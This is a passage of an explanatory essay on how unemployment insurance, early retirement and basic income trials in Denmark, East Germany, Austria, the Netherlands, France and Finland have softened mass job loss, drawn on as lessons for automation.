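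Benefits may also affect which jobs survive new technology. In *Governing the Digital Transition*, Golboyz (2025) compared 19 industries in 12 European countries from 1998 to 2019. Where unemployment benefits were generous, the spread of computers and communications technology coincided with a shift toward higher-status occupations. One explanation is that generous benefits let people wait for a job that suits their skills, so firms have to offer better jobs to attract them.

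This too is a correlation. Employment can shift toward better jobs because workers move up, or because the worst jobs disappear and the people who did them stay unemployed. Golboyz acknowledges the second possibility and argues that low-skilled workers would need training as well as benefits.

### Who pays, and what changed in 2026

Members' contributions could not finance the system in a deep slump. One month of the maximum benefit equals 54 monthly contributions, so once more than about 2% of members draw it, the rest of the money has to come from other sources, mainly taxes. If 20% of members were unemployed, the rate Amodei has warned of, today's contributions would cover only about 9% of the cost. Danish insurance works because most members are employed at any given time. KL's *Oplæg beskæftigelsesreformen*, a presentation by the association of Danish municipalities, counts 246,000 people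 who drew the benefit at some point in 2024, many of them briefly.

In April 2025, politicians agreed to cut 2.7 billion kroner a year from the employment services that come with the benefit. Their criticism of the old system is plausible, since people attended 2.4 million interviews a year and caseworkers spent as long documenting them as holding them. The agreement removes about half a million interviews and nine out of ten sanctions for vulnerable people. Since July 2026, municipalities have no longer had to run a job center.

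Larsen (2026), in *Dansk Metal*, reports that the metalworkers' union has warned against treating the reform as a savings exercise and says it is ready to take more responsibility if its unemployed members don't get the help they need. An advantage of insurance funds with ties to unions is that recipients have the backing of an organization with working members. The hundred or so people in Marienthal's job guarantee had no comparable organization behind them when their program ended.

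The reform is still under way. STAR, the Danish labor market agency, expects in its newsletter *IT-nyhedsbrev 2026 3* (2026) that a new main law on employment services will take effect in January 2027. The changes come while unemployment is barely rising. It grew by the equivalent of only 100 full-time people in September 2026, according to Jobindsats' *Stigning i ledigheden på 100 fuldtidspersoner i september 2026* (2026). Cutting services is easier when few voters need them, but rebuilding them during a wave of layoffs would be slow.

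A new four-party government took office in June 2026. Its program, Statsministeriet's *Det politiske grundlag for firkløverregeringen*, predicts deep and lasting changes in the labor market. The government wants to discuss a retraining fund for people whose skills AI will make less useful and for others who have worked for many years. The 2025 agreement widened access to vocational courses at 110% of the normal benefit, but it also abolished a training fund for the unemployed and a job rotation scheme.

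Another idea in the program is to let people work fewer hours for a time, with their insurance fund making up some of the lost pay. It is meant for former full-time workers in exceptional circumstances. If Denmark adopted it more widely, the same funds could support many people working shorter hours instead of a few who had lost their jobs entirely.

For now, though, the government is planning for more work. The City of Copenhagen's summary of the government's program lists a target of 35,000 additional full-time workers by 2035 (Københavns Kommune, *Regeringsgrundlag*, 2026). The government also wants to restore Great Prayer Day, a public holiday its predecessors abolished, but only once employment has risen enough to make up for the lost day of work.

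Generous insurance might also keep people who fear for their jobs from turning to radical parties, and cutting it might push them toward those parties, but the Danish case can't settle either point. Denmark's benefits haven't kept the radical right out of parliament. The Danish People's Party has held seats there for decades and signed the 2025 agreement alongside the Social Democrats. But one country's history can't show how many votes the party would have won without those benefits.

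## East Germany after 1990: sudden job loss with West German benefits

East Germany lost about a third of its jobs within four years of joining the West German economy. Local contributions to an insurance system like Denmark's would have fallen far short of covering losses on that scale. West German taxpayers and workers paid most of the cost. This makes East Germany one of the closest modern parallels to sudden, widespread job loss in a place with generous benefits.

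### From full employment to mass layoffs

The communist German Democratic Republic (GDR) had almost no unemployment. *Trust we lost* (Kellermann, 2022) explains that its state-owned firms used extra workers to make up for outdated machinery. The Berlin Wall fell in November 1989, and East Germany adopted the West German mark on July 1, 1990, before political reunification.

East German wages were converted into West German marks at one to one, although the East German mark had previously traded at four to one. A monthly wage of 1,000 East German marks, once worth about 250 West German marks, now cost the employer 1,000 West German marks. Most firms immediately became unprofitable. Economists had warned that this would destroy a huge number of jobs, but the federal government wanted a visible sign of unity.

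The Treuhandanstalt (Treuhand), a public agency set up to privatize the GDR's firms, started work on the same day. It began with about 8,500 companies and 4.1 million employees, roughly one in four East Germans, according to *Privatizations Spark Socialist Backlash* (Hager, Hennicke and colleagues, 2022). The Treuhand sold 57% of the firms, returned 15% to owners who had lost them under the Nazis or the GDR, and closed 28%.

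When the agency shut down at the end of 1994, only about 1.5 million jobs remained in its companies. The economy as a whole had lost 2.5 to 3 million of its 8.5 million jobs. Highly educated people lost their jobs too. *Meet me in the middle* (2017) reports that the number of research and development staff fell to as little as 30% of its 1989 level by 1993.

### How the welfare state absorbed the shock

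Official unemployment was 15.7% in 1994, about half the share of jobs that had disappeared. It was lower because some people had found new work, others had moved or were commuting to the West, and the government had placed very large numbers in programs that kept them out of the unemployment count.

- Short-time work. This benefit normally replaces part of workers' pay when a firm cuts hours for a while. Until the end of 1991, eastern firms could also use it for jobs that were never coming back. About two million people were receiving it in the spring of 1991, many of them on zero hours, which meant they were still employees but had nothing to do.
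- Early retirement. People in their mid-to-late fifties could stop work on about 65% of their last net pay until their pension began. More than 800,000 were doing so in 1993.
- Public job schemes. The state paid for temporary work such as clearing old industrial sites. These schemes employed about 400,000 people in 1992.
- Retraining. Nearly half a million people were on courses in 1992, often without a job waiting at the end.
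- Pension conversion. GDR pensions also converted at one to one and then rose along with eastern wages. A standard pension went from about 40% of the western level in mid-1990 to about 80% by the mid-1990s.

People who were openly unemployed received 63% of their last net pay, or 68% if they had children. They could receive this benefit for a few months to more than two and a half years, depending on their age and work history. After that, they could get means-tested aid, which paid a lower rate but had no fixed time limit. Today, a low-paid Dane gets a larger share of lost pay but loses the insurance benefit after two years.

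In the early 1990s, net public transfers to the East came to roughly 4% to 5% of West German GDP each year, including spending on roads and local government as well as benefits. West Germany could afford them because it had about four times as many people as the East and most of its workers still had jobs.

The programs differed a lot in what they offered besides money. On Jahoda's account, a job scheme could give people a daily structure and contact with others, while short-time work at zero hours gave them little beyond formal status as employees. But short-time work delayed when two million people had to call themselves unemployed.

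### Higher incomes and scattered protest

Incomes and consumption rose for most East Germans, and pensioners did especially well. New Lines Magazine's *The phantom far-right menace in Germany's east* reports that transfers helped bring eastern salaries and GDP per head to around 80% of western levels by the early 2000s. Saxony-Anhalt, one of the hardest-hit states, now has a GDP per head of 38,452 euros, which is higher than in Japan or South Korea, according to The Nation (2026).

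Hager and colleagues cite a count of 1,032 protests between 1990 and 1993, most against privatization. In March 1991, 60,000 people demonstrated. On April 1, the Treuhand's president, Detlev Rohwedder, was shot dead at home. The Red Army Faction, a left-wing terrorist group, claimed responsibility, but the murder remains unsolved.

The best-known dispute came in 1993 at the Bischofferode potash mine, which employed about 1,000 people. The Treuhand had arranged a merger with a West German competitor, which planned to close the mine. Miners occupied it and staged an 81-day hunger strike that drew worldwide attention, but the mine still closed.

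None of this grew into a lasting revolt. Steady benefits probably helped, and so did free elections and the chance to leave for the West. As in Marienthal, strikes also gave workers little leverage once their workplaces were closing anyway. But no comparable region went through the same shock without West German money, so it's impossible to say how much the benefits contributed to keeping the peace.

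### Fewer births, emigration and lost status

In 1985 East German women were having more than 1.7 children each, according to the historian Katja Hoyer. By 1993 and 1994 the rate had fallen to about 0.8, one of the lowest ever recorded. Insecurity is an obvious explanation. Another is that women in the GDR had tended to have children young, and many now switched to the western pattern of having them later. The rate recovered in the following years, but the missing births left a permanent gap in the population.

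*Inventor Mobility After the Fall of the Berlin Wall* (2024) reports that 14% of East Germans had moved west by 1999. Those who left tended to be younger and better educated than those who stayed, and more of them were women, according to *How a Demographic Doom Loop Helped Germany's Far Right* (2025). One steel town described in Social Science Works' *Democracy Under Pressure* lost more than half of its 54,000 inhabitants after 1989. Births there fell from 813 in 1970 to 153 in 2022, and by then half the population was over 55.

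Many people who stayed felt that their working lives had lost their value. West Germans held most of the positions at the Treuhand, and the managers that western firms sent to help were often young and inexperienced. Eurozine's *The price of unity* describes an extensive replacement of elites in the East. Benefits could do little about that, and being one of millions in the same position didn't remove the harm. Kellermann found that people who had lost their jobs in those years were less satisfied with their lives than other East Germans in surveys from 1995 to 2020. In the mid-1990s, they were also 3 to 4 percentage points less likely to feel that they controlled their own lives.

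### Distrust, and a turn to the left

Kellermann used a long-running household survey to compare East Germans who lost their jobs through a layoff or closure between July 1990 and December 1994 with those who did not. The comparison controlled for age, education, current income, current unemployment and several other characteristics.

| Outcome after 1994 | Difference for people who had lost a job |
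| --- | --- |
| Agrees that people can generally be trusted | 7.0 points lower |
| Interested in politics | 3.2 points lower |
| Identifies with no party | 3.3 points higher |
| Prefers a party of the far left or far right | 2.4 points higher |

These effects are modest, but some lasted a long time. The gap in trust was still there in 2008 but was no longer clear in 2013 or 2018. Kellermann also followed the same people from year to year in the early 1990s. East Germans became less interested in politics after losing a job, which suggests that job loss caused the decline, but their support for radical parties did not rise. West Germans who lost jobs in the same years showed no comparable loss of interest. Kellermann's explanation is that East Germans could blame a government agency for their job losses.

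Across municipalities, for every ten Treuhand jobs lost per 100 residents, the far-left vote in elections from 1994 to 2021 was about 1.6 percentage points higher and the far-right vote about 0.4 points lower. The extra left-wing votes went mainly to the GDR's former ruling party, which became the Party of Democratic Socialism (PDS) and later Die Linke. Because Kellermann held local unemployment and migration constant, the estimates would exclude any far-right gains that resulted from people leaving after job losses.

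To study the early swing to the left, Hager and colleagues compared how the PDS vote changed between 1990 and 1994 in municipalities with and without privatizations. They found that privatization added 1.5 points. The effect was no larger where privatization had eliminated more jobs, and individuals did not turn to the PDS after their first spell of unemployment. This conflicts with Kellermann's municipal result, perhaps because the two studies cover different years and measure the shock differently.

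Who bought the firm did matter. The PDS gained nothing when East German managers bought it. Its gains came from the other sales, which mostly benefited westerners. In Greifswald, for example, two managers of a meat company had bank approval for a loan to buy it, but the Treuhand sold it to a West German investor. Hager and colleagues conclude that voters were reacting to unfairness more than to hardship. If that is right, generous benefits for displaced workers would not be enough to make automation acceptable, because people would also care who ended up owning the machines.

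### The elections of September 2026

Support for the far right in eastern Germany is much higher now than in the 1990s. The Alternative for Germany (AfD), founded in 2013 to oppose the euro rescue, became an anti-immigration party within a few years. On September 6, 2026, it won 43.8% of the vote in Saxony-Anhalt and 39 of the 83 seats in the state parliament, according to Chatham House's *The AfD’s victory in Saxony-Anhalt marks a turning point for Germany* (2026). The state's intelligence service had classified the AfD's state branch as right-wing extremist in 2023. The Christian Democrats (CDU), who led the federal government during reunification, fell to 17.2% from 37.1% five years earlier, according to Euractiv's *Die AfD erzielt bei den Wahlen in Sachsen-Anhalt einen Erdrutschsieg* (2026).

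Two weeks later the AfD also came first in Mecklenburg-Vorpommern, ahead of the Social Democrats but without enough support to govern alone. The CDU missed the 5% threshold and dropped out of a state parliament for the first time, according to n-tv's *AfD in Mecklenburg-Vorpommern vor der SPD* (2026). In December, Saxony-Anhalt's parliament elected the AfD's candidate, Ulrich Siegmund, as state premier on the second ballot. He is the party's first state premier, according to ZDFheute's *AfD-Politiker Siegmund im zweiten Wahlgang zum Ministerpräsidenten von Sachsen-Anhalt gewählt* (2026).

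This is still social stability by a narrow definition, since power changed hands through an election. Political participation also rose, with the AfD gaining an estimated 157,000 former non-voters in Saxony-Anhalt, according to Chatham House. But 35 years after the layoffs, the parties that managed reunification have lost much of their support.

### What else could explain the vote?

**Dictatorship.** GDR citizens grew up under secret police surveillance, which research cited by Kellermann links to lower trust in other people and in institutions. They had also never voted in a free national election before 1990. This history could help explain why eastern and western voters differ, but not Kellermann's results, which compare East Germans with each other. It also doesn't easily explain why the AfD's 2017 result ranged from 13% in Potsdam to 35% in part of Saxony, as *How Stalin and Roosevelt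 influenced the federal elections in 2017* reports. The youngest AfD voters don't remember the GDR, though they may have learned attitudes from parents who do.

**Out-migration.** Saxony-Anhalt has lost roughly a quarter of its population since reunification. Höhne, Kölzer and Träger analyzed more than 1,400 eastern municipalities and found more AfD support where the population had shrunk over the long term, according to João Ferreira Dias's commentary on the 2026 result. *Migration is Driving Support For the Radical Right* (Dancygier, Dehdari and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar correlation across 28 European countries.

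Emigration raised the far right's vote share partly because the people who left were less likely to vote for it, but a rough calculation suggests that this effect is fairly small. Suppose a quarter of Saxony-Anhalt's voters had moved away and only 20% of them would have chosen the AfD. If they had all stayed, the party's share would have been about 38% instead of 44%. That probably overstates the effect, since some of the population decline comes from low birth rates. Any larger effect would have to come from how emigration changed the places left behind, for example by closing schools and making people feel that the future was elsewhere.

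Many people left East Germany because jobs had disappeared, so some of the political effect of out-migration was an indirect effect of the job losses.

**Attitudes to immigration.** Schröder, Rehm and Röcke (2026), in *Supporters of Germany’s far-right AfD party are concerned about immigration*, analyzed surveys of about 32,000 people across Germany from 2014 to 2024. Concern about immigration was the strongest predictor of AfD support every year. By itself, it accounted for about 75% of the variation that their full model explained. Income, education, life satisfaction and economic worries accounted for the rest.

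That is strong evidence against the idea that AfD voters are simply poor. But the full model explained only about 12% of the variation in support. The study also measured people's current circumstances but not whether they or their parents had lost a job in 1991. And worry about immigration is so close to the AfD's central message that it may be the last step in a longer chain of causes.

Immigration can't explain why the East differs from the West, since foreign nationals make up only 7.9% of the population in Saxony-Anhalt, compared with 14.9% in Germany as a whole. *The Election of the AfD and the Collective Identity of East Germans* (Pickel and Pickel, 2026) used a 2023 survey in Saxony to examine what distinguishes eastern voters. Hostility to Muslims and alienation from the party system predicted identification with the AfD. So did a belief that the East as a whole is treated worse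 than the West, although this belief did not predict AfD identification in West Germany. The belief mostly did not reflect people's own experiences, so even someone who kept a good job throughout the 1990s can hold it.

Germany's economy has barely grown in recent years, and the AfD has gained in the West as well, as openDemocracy's *Germany’s far-right surge is not just about the east* points out. Unemployment in Saxony-Anhalt was 8.2% in August 2026, and company insolvencies rose by almost a quarter in 2025. Voters can worry about plant closures without remembering those after 1990, although the memory probably makes the worry worse.

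### How much did the job shock matter?

Job loss seems to have had very little direct effect on AfD voting. If about a third of workers lost a job and this made each of them 2.4 percentage points more likely to prefer a radical party, support for such parties would rise by 0.8 points among the generation that was working in 1990. Most of that increase probably went to the radical left. The timing also fits a direct explanation poorly, since the AfD was founded almost two decades after the Treuhand closed.

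The gap between East and West also puts a rough upper limit on the job shock's effect on the AfD vote. In the 2025 federal election, the AfD won more than 30% in the East and about 18% in the West, which had no Treuhand. Even if the job shock explained the whole gap, it would account for less than half of the party's eastern vote, and the legacy of dictatorship and other regional differences also contribute to the gap. My best reading of these studies is that the job shock added several percentage points, mostly through emigration and a shared memory of unfair treatment, but nobody has measured those indirect effects well enough to be confident.

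East Germans could also move a few hundred kilometers to a richer labor market, where they already spoke the language and held citizenship. Kellermann found that the drops in trust and political interest were concentrated among people who had stayed in the East. Movers may have been more optimistic to begin with, so this doesn't prove that leaving protected them. But if automation reduced the demand for labor everywhere at once, workers would have no stronger labor market to move to and no unaffected workforce elsewhere to fund their benefits.

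## Early retirement in Austria, France and the Netherlands

Western European governments were already paying older workers to retire early before early retirement cushioned East Germany's job losses. They began in the 1970s, when oil shocks and factory closures pushed up unemployment. Most of these workers were still able to work. They received a steady income, and many could also describe themselves as retired, which was socially respectable.

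### Three ways out of work

An early pension was the most direct route out of work. In 1972 France guaranteed about 70% of former pay to workers over 60 who lost their jobs, and in 1977 it extended the guarantee to people who resigned. In 1982 the French state began to fund early retirement at firms that promised to hire a replacement, and in 1983 it cut the normal pension age from 65 to 60. Dutch unions and employers negotiated schemes industry by industry until almost every sector had one.

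Austria, where the average person retired at 58, relied heavily on unemployment benefits to support early retirement. *Fatal Attraction?* (Kuhn, Wuellrich and Zweimüller, 2014) describes how a man with a long career, who could draw a pension at 60, could leave his job at 58. He could spend a year on unemployment benefits and another on a "special income support" that paid 25% more, and then start his pension. He was officially unemployed for part of that time but had no real prospect of working again.

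The third route was disability insurance, and the Netherlands used it more than any other country. The Dutch scheme, the WAO, began in 1967 and paid 80% of a fully disabled worker's last wage, potentially until pension age. Until 1987, officials could treat partly disabled people as fully disabled if they were unlikely to find suitable work, so a worker with a bad back could qualify for the full benefit because the local factory had closed.

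By 1990 nearly 900,000 people in the Netherlands, a country of 15 million, were drawing disability benefits, and Prime Minister Ruud Lubbers said the country was sick. Many recipients had serious health problems, but economists concluded that a large share were hidden unemployed. These people would have counted as jobless if the WAO, the disability insurance scheme, had not offered them more money than unemployment benefits, and for longer.

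Early retirement suited almost everyone involved. Employers could shed their most expensive workers without a fight over dismissals. Unions could protect younger members while getting older ones a decent income. Workers who had started at 15 in a steel mill felt they had done enough, and governments could report lower unemployment. All taxpayers and contributors shared the cost, so no single group had much reason to object.

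The bill still grew, and cutting it was unpopular. About a quarter of a million people protested in The Hague in 1991 against plans to reduce disability benefits. The Dutch Labor Party, which had backed the cuts in government, lost a quarter of its seats at the next election. Later reforms tightened the medical test and made employers pay for sick workers for longer, and new claims fell sharply. Other countries also closed their routes into early retirement. Sjöberg reports in *Work retirement transitions and mental health* that the share of people aged 55 to 64 with a job rose from 48% in 1990 to around 60% in 2016 across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

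### Did it free jobs for the young?

One of the main arguments for early retirement was that each older worker who left would make room for a younger one. The American economists Jonathan Gruber and David Wise organized research teams in twelve countries to test this, and published the results in 2010. The teams found no evidence that moving older people out of work gave young people more jobs. Employment in the two groups tended to rise and fall together, even after the researchers accounted for the state of the economy.

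The likely reason is that an economy doesn't have a fixed number of jobs. Retirees' benefits have to come from taxes or contributions, which make hiring more expensive, and young workers often can't do the job a 58-year-old has just left.

The argument that early retirement opens up jobs for young people holds up better within a single firm. After Italy abruptly raised its pension age in 2011, the economists Tito Boeri, Pietro Garibaldi and Espen Moen found that firms with more older workers who had to stay on hired fewer young people. This is compatible with the twelve-country evidence, since a firm may have a limited number of posts in the short run even if the economy doesn't. Under mass automation, the number of jobs left for people might be much closer to fixed. Early retirement could then be a way to share them, but we can't judge from the twelve-country evidence how well it would work.

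### The Austrian steel regions

Sick people tend to retire early, so comparing death rates between early and later retirees would make early retirement appear to shorten lives even if it were harmless. Austria unintentionally provided a better test.

In June 1988 the Austrian government responded to a crisis in the steel industry by extending unemployment benefits to 209 weeks in 28 of the country's roughly 100 labor market districts. Residents qualified if they were at least 50 and had worked for 15 of the previous 25 years. A man in one of these districts could now stop work at 55, draw unemployment benefits for four years and special income support for one, and start his pension at 60. A similar man elsewhere had to wait until 58 to stop work. The program ran until July 1993.

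Kuhn and colleagues compared blue-collar workers in the two sets of districts. Where a man lived affected when he could retire but should not otherwise have affected his health, so they could attribute a difference in death rates to earlier retirement. *Fatal Attraction?* (Kuhn, Staubli and colleagues, 2020), the final version of the study, reports that eligible men left work 5.5 months earlier on average. Each year of earlier exit raised a man's risk of premature death by 5.5% and brought his death forward by 2.2 months. Eligible women left 8.5 months earlier, with no significant effect on their risk of death.

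The estimate for men fell from 13% in the 2014 paper to 6.8% in its 2018 revision, *Fatal Attraction?* (Kuhn, Staubli and colleagues). The simplest calculation in the 2014 paper also gave a smaller effect that could have been due to chance. The direction of the effect is therefore more believable than its exact size. Death rates in eligible and ineligible districts were similar before the program, which supports comparing them. But the government chose the eligible districts because the steel crisis had hit them hard, so the crisis itself could have caused some of the harm.

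The 2014 paper, based on 17,590 workers, has the most detail on why the men died. Heart disease, alcohol-related illness and vehicle accidents accounted for 78% of the extra deaths, although they caused only 24% of all deaths in the sample. Retiring a year earlier reduced a man's long-run income by only about 2.5%, which could explain at most a tenth of the effect on mortality. The harm was concentrated among men who were already in poor health. The extra deaths seem to have resulted less from poverty than from men with existing problems drinking more, smoking more or moving less once they had no job to go to.

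### The Dutch civil servants

When the Dutch government reorganized in 2005, it let some of its employees retire early, for that year only. *The Causal Effect of Retirement on Mortality*, a working paper (Zweerink 2013), lists the terms. Civil servants aged 55 or over with ten years of unbroken service could receive up to 70% of their final pay for up to eight years, or until they turned 65. A department could make the offer only if doing so would save another civil servant from a forced layoff.

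The government announced the offer in April 2004, and departments decided later that year whom to approach, so nobody could have planned for it years ahead. The researchers compared civil servants aged 55 to 60 in 2005 with slightly younger colleagues who were not eligible, and with people of the same ages in earlier years. They left out anyone who had recently been in the hospital.

*The causal effect of retirement on mortality* (Bloemen, Hochguertel and Zweerink, 2017) finds that early retirement reduced a man's risk of dying within five years by 2.6 percentage points. An earlier working paper version put the drop at 2.5 points, or 42%, and found the largest effect in the first year and fewer deaths from stroke. Relief from a stressful job is one plausible explanation. The results for women failed a statistical check and don't show cause and effect.

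Without the correction for who chose to retire, men who retired early were 0.6 percentage points more likely to die within five years, the opposite of the corrected result.

A 42% drop is very large for healthy office workers. The data did not show who had received an offer, or distinguish central government staff from some other public employees. If managers made the offer mainly to particular kinds of people, such as those who were often ill, the result would apply to them and not to civil servants in general.

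### Why the results differ

| | Austrian steel regions | Dutch civil service |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Men studied | Blue-collar workers who could leave for good from 55 | Civil servants who could leave from 55 |
| How they left | Layoff or resignation (the records don't distinguish) | Accepted an offer from their employer |
| Income before the pension | Unemployment benefits, then special support | Up to 70% of final pay |
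| Official status at first | Unemployed | Early retiree |
| Effect on men's deaths | Risk of premature death 5.5% higher per year of earlier exit | Risk of dying within five years 2.6 points lower |

The best-supported explanation is that the Dutch men chose to leave and many of the Austrians did not. Kuhn and colleagues tested this in 2014 using Austrian severance pay, which jumped at certain work anniversaries. At ten years with a firm, for example, it rose from three months' salary to four. Someone who left shortly before an anniversary missed out on a good deal of money, so they had probably been laid off. Someone who left shortly after one was more likely to have chosen the date. Early exit raised the risk of death among men who left just before an anniversary, but had only a small and statistically insignificant effect among those who left just after.

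The test is indirect, and Kuhn and colleagues call it suggestive. Layoffs also hit different kinds of firms and workers. But the result fits the Danish plant closures, where nobody chose to leave and deaths rose steeply.

The type of job probably mattered too. Steelworkers' jobs were harder on the body than civil servants' jobs, but the Austrian deaths don't suggest that steelworkers gained more from stopping. This may be because civil servants had more money, better health and more hobbies to retire to. By contrast, in studies that Chan and colleagues review, people leaving low-status or physically demanding jobs often gained a sense of purpose.

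The Dutch men also had a better reason to give for leaving work. Each had accepted an official offer, and his departure had helped a colleague keep a job. An Austrian who left at 55 could spend four years unemployed in a region where the main industry was failing. Neither study measured how the men saw themselves, so this explanation needs other evidence.

Results from other countries are mixed. In a French study described in Zweerink's paper, men who had to retire a year later were 1.5 percentage points more likely to die within four years. In an American study of early retirement offers by employers, leaving early briefly improved people's health but had no effect on deaths. Retirement therefore affects people differently, and a government planning to move people out of work could expect better results from offering them early retirement than from dismissing them.

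### When the unemployed become retirees

The clearest evidence on status comes from people who were already unemployed when they retired. The economists Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb followed people through a long-running survey and found that unemployed Germans became more satisfied with life at retirement, though their income and routine stayed much the same. To check that this wasn't simply the pleasure of retiring, they compared the unemployed with people who retired from a job. Van de Kraats, Galama and Lindeboom (2022) note in *Why life gets better after age 50, for some* that the unemployed gained more.

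Jahoda's latent functions alone would not predict the improvement, because a retiree gets no more time structure or regular activity than an unemployed person. Of the functions on Jahoda's list, only status clearly changed, because these people no longer had to explain why they weren't working.

A wider study, *Why life gets better after age 50, for some* (van de Kraats, Galama and colleagues, 2022; 2024 revision), reached a similar conclusion about depression. It followed men aged 50 and over in ten European countries, counting them as unemployed if they worked less than ten hours a week and had no pension or disability benefit. The researchers looked at what happened when the unemployed men passed the earliest age for claiming a public pension, comparing them with unemployed men who had not yet reached it. That age ranged from 56 to 64, depending on country and year of birth.

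Passing the threshold reduced the share of men with signs of depression by 23 percentage points on average. Chan and colleagues give this as 23%, which would probably be a much smaller change. Wachtel reports in *What happens when society stops expecting you to work?* that the improvement grew from 18 points after one year to 37 points after five. For comparison, widowed people were about 10 points more likely to show signs of depression.

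This is remarkable because the men had only reached an age at which other men were starting to draw a pension, and had not started drawing one themselves. As more people their age stopped working, more of them began to describe themselves as retired. Passing the threshold made no difference to employed men, who were already meeting society's expectations, or to disabled men, whom nobody expected to work. It made no difference to women either, probably because fewer women in that generation had paid jobs.

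Van de Kraats and colleagues checked whether higher benefits, a more secure income or having more friends free during the day could explain the improvement, and found no support for any of them. But they note in the 2022 version that pressure to work comes from officials as well as from relatives and neighbors. Some men may have felt better because the employment office stopped pressing them to look for work. If so, governments in countries like Denmark, where the welfare system includes a duty to look for work, could remove that pressure without waiting for attitudes to change.

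Like the British finding on unemployed partners and neighbors, this result is encouraging for mass automation. But the peers in the European study were retiring, which is socially accepted. People might react differently if their peers had all been laid off.

### Forced exits and fading memory

Chan and colleagues report that 20% to 30% of workers feel they were forced to retire, typically by poor health, a layoff or the need to care for a relative. These people have worse physical and mental health than voluntary retirees, even after researchers control for income, earlier health and type of job. People who retire to have more time for their family or interests don't show the same decline in mental health as those whose employer forced them out.

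Some of this gap may reflect reverse causation, since people who are miserable in retirement may decide in hindsight that it wasn't a free choice. The Austrian severance test avoids this problem by using dates of departure instead of people's own accounts, and its results point the same way.

Most people move into retirement smoothly. In one American study that Chan and colleagues cite, wellbeing changed little for about 70% of retirees, fell and then recovered for 25%, and improved steadily for 5%, often after they left a job they disliked. The study found no group whose wellbeing declined permanently. However, it included only people who lived for about eight years after retiring, so it would have missed those whom retirement harmed most.

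Retirees can lose mental sharpness even if they are happy. The economists Susann Rohwedder and Robert Willis compared memory test scores in the United States, England and continental Europe. People in their early sixties did worse in countries where pension rules encouraged early retirement. This suggests that the rules contributed to the difference, which was not just a result of people with failing memory retiring early. Critics later pointed out that older people in the early-retiring countries also had less schooling, and that ignoring this exaggerates the effect.

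Studies that follow the same people over time avoid that objection. In a long-running study of British civil servants, verbal memory declined about 38% faster after retirement than before, beyond what aging alone would explain. The study found no clear effect on other abilities, such as reasoning. Chan and colleagues treat the link between retirement and cognitive decline as established and report that the decline is worse for men.

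The decline may not be inevitable. Older people who volunteer tend to have better cognitive and physical health, and Chan and colleagues report benefits from as little as one hour a week. Healthier people are also more likely to volunteer, so simple comparisons probably overstate the benefit. But a pension system could easily do more to help retirees find something useful to do, at little cost compared with the pensions.

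### France's fight over 64

Pensions are among the most widely supported benefits. In January 2023 the French government announced that it would raise the minimum pension age from 62 to 64 by 2030 and bring forward the planned requirement of 43 years of contributions for a full pension. It argued that the system was heading for lasting deficits. France had about four contributors for every retiree in 1960 and now has about 1.7.

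In most polls, around two-thirds of people opposed the change. All the main unions jointly called 14 days of strikes and marches between January and June. On March 7, the Interior Ministry counted 1.28 million protesters, while the CGT union claimed 3.5 million. Opponents said the reform would fall hardest on people who had started work young or had physically demanding jobs, while people who had studied longer would have had to work until 64 anyway to complete their contributions.

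The government lacked a reliable majority, so it used a constitutional power to pass the law without a final vote in the National Assembly. This angered many people who might have accepted the reform itself. A no-confidence motion failed by nine votes, and the Constitutional Council approved the higher age in April.

President Emmanuel Macron called an early election in 2024 that left no party with a majority, and two prime ministers lost office within a year. In October 2025 a third, Sébastien Lecornu, offered to suspend the reform until January 2028 to win the Socialists' support, which he needed to stay in office. Parliament wrote the suspension into the social security budget that December.

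The suspension applies to pensions that start from September 2026. People born in early 1964 can therefore retire at 62 years and nine months instead of 63, and the first of them reached that age in the fall of 2026. The same law still raises the pension age to 64, but for people born from 1969 instead of 1968. The winner of the presidential election due in April 2027 will have to decide whether the increase resumes.

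Most of the protesters were workers defending pensions they expected to receive themselves, and they could strike. This gives pensions protection that the job guarantee in Marienthal never had, since most voters will never be long-term unemployed but almost all hope to reach old age. The same support makes pensions hard to adjust when the number of contributors falls. Unrest over France's pension system was greatest when the government tried to make it more affordable.

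### Could younger people become retirees?

If being called retired rather than unemployed matters so much, one cheap response to automation would be to classify more people as retired. The European study gives some reason for hope, because the age at which men felt relief depended on the law rather than biology, and ranged from 56 in some places to 64 in others. Governments have changed the age at which people can respectably stop working, and they could change it again.

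But people accept retirement as something the retiree has earned. Chan and colleagues cite research describing it as a reward for having "paid one's dues", and the schemes' rules reflect the same idea. The Austrian program required 15 years of work, the Dutch offer required ten, and a full French pension takes about four decades. A 50-year-old replaced by a machine can plausibly claim to have contributed, unlike a 23-year-old who has never found a first job.

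One answer is to require a shorter record. American soldiers can retire on a pension after 20 years, often around 40, and few people call them idle. They earned the pension through service that the public respects, though many also go on to a second career. Another answer is to count more kinds of contribution. France and Germany already give parents pension credits for raising children, and a government could do the same for volunteering, caring for relatives or civic service.

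Nobody has tested whether a status earned this way would protect a 35-year-old's mental health as a pension age seems to protect that of a 62-year-old man. If nearly everyone else aged 35 still had a job, the person who held the status and their neighbors might not accept it as real retirement. The people paying for the pension would also have to accept it, and they could be supporting someone who retired at 35 for 50 years, compared with perhaps 25 for someone who retired at 62.

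## Basic income trials in Finland, Germany and the United States

A basic income would go to everyone, so governments would not have to decide who has worked long enough to stop. A 23-year-old who has never had a job would get as much as a laid-off steelworker. No country pays a basic income that people could live on, but researchers in Finland, Germany and the United States have given regular cash to randomly chosen people for two or three years and compared them with similar people who got little or nothing extra.

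None of the three trials paid everyone in a community. In their review of American pilots, Corinth and Mayhew (2026) use a Stanford definition of guaranteed income that includes any program of regular, unconditional payments. All three trials fit that definition but differ in almost everything else.

| | Finland | Germany | United States |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Payment | €560 a month | €1,200 a month | $1,000 a month |
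| Period | 2017–2018 | 2021–2024 | 2020–2023 |
| Recipients | 2,000 | 122, of whom 107 were in the study | 1,000 |
| Comparison group | About 173,000 people on ordinary benefits | 1,580 people paid small fees for surveys | 2,000 people who got $50 a month |
| Eligible people | Unemployed, aged 25–58 | Living alone on a modest income, aged 21–40 | In low-income households, aged 21–40 |
| Working at the start | On unemployment benefits | 94% | 58% |

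### Finland: the same money without the duties

Kela, the Finnish social insurance agency, chose the trial's 2,000 recipients at random from people on its basic unemployment benefits in November 2016. They could not refuse, so the results don't depend on who volunteered.

The payment was tax-free and about equal to the basic unemployment benefit after tax, so recipients who stayed unemployed were hardly better off. But they no longer had to look for work to get the 560 euros, and they kept the money if they found a job. The economists Jouko Verho, Kari Hämäläinen and Ohto Kanninen calculated that the share of a full-time wage lost to taxes and reduced benefits fell by 23 percentage points.

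Recipients in Finland worked about as much as the control group in the first year. Kela found that from November 2017 to October 2018, recipients had jobs for 78 days on average, about six more than the control group.

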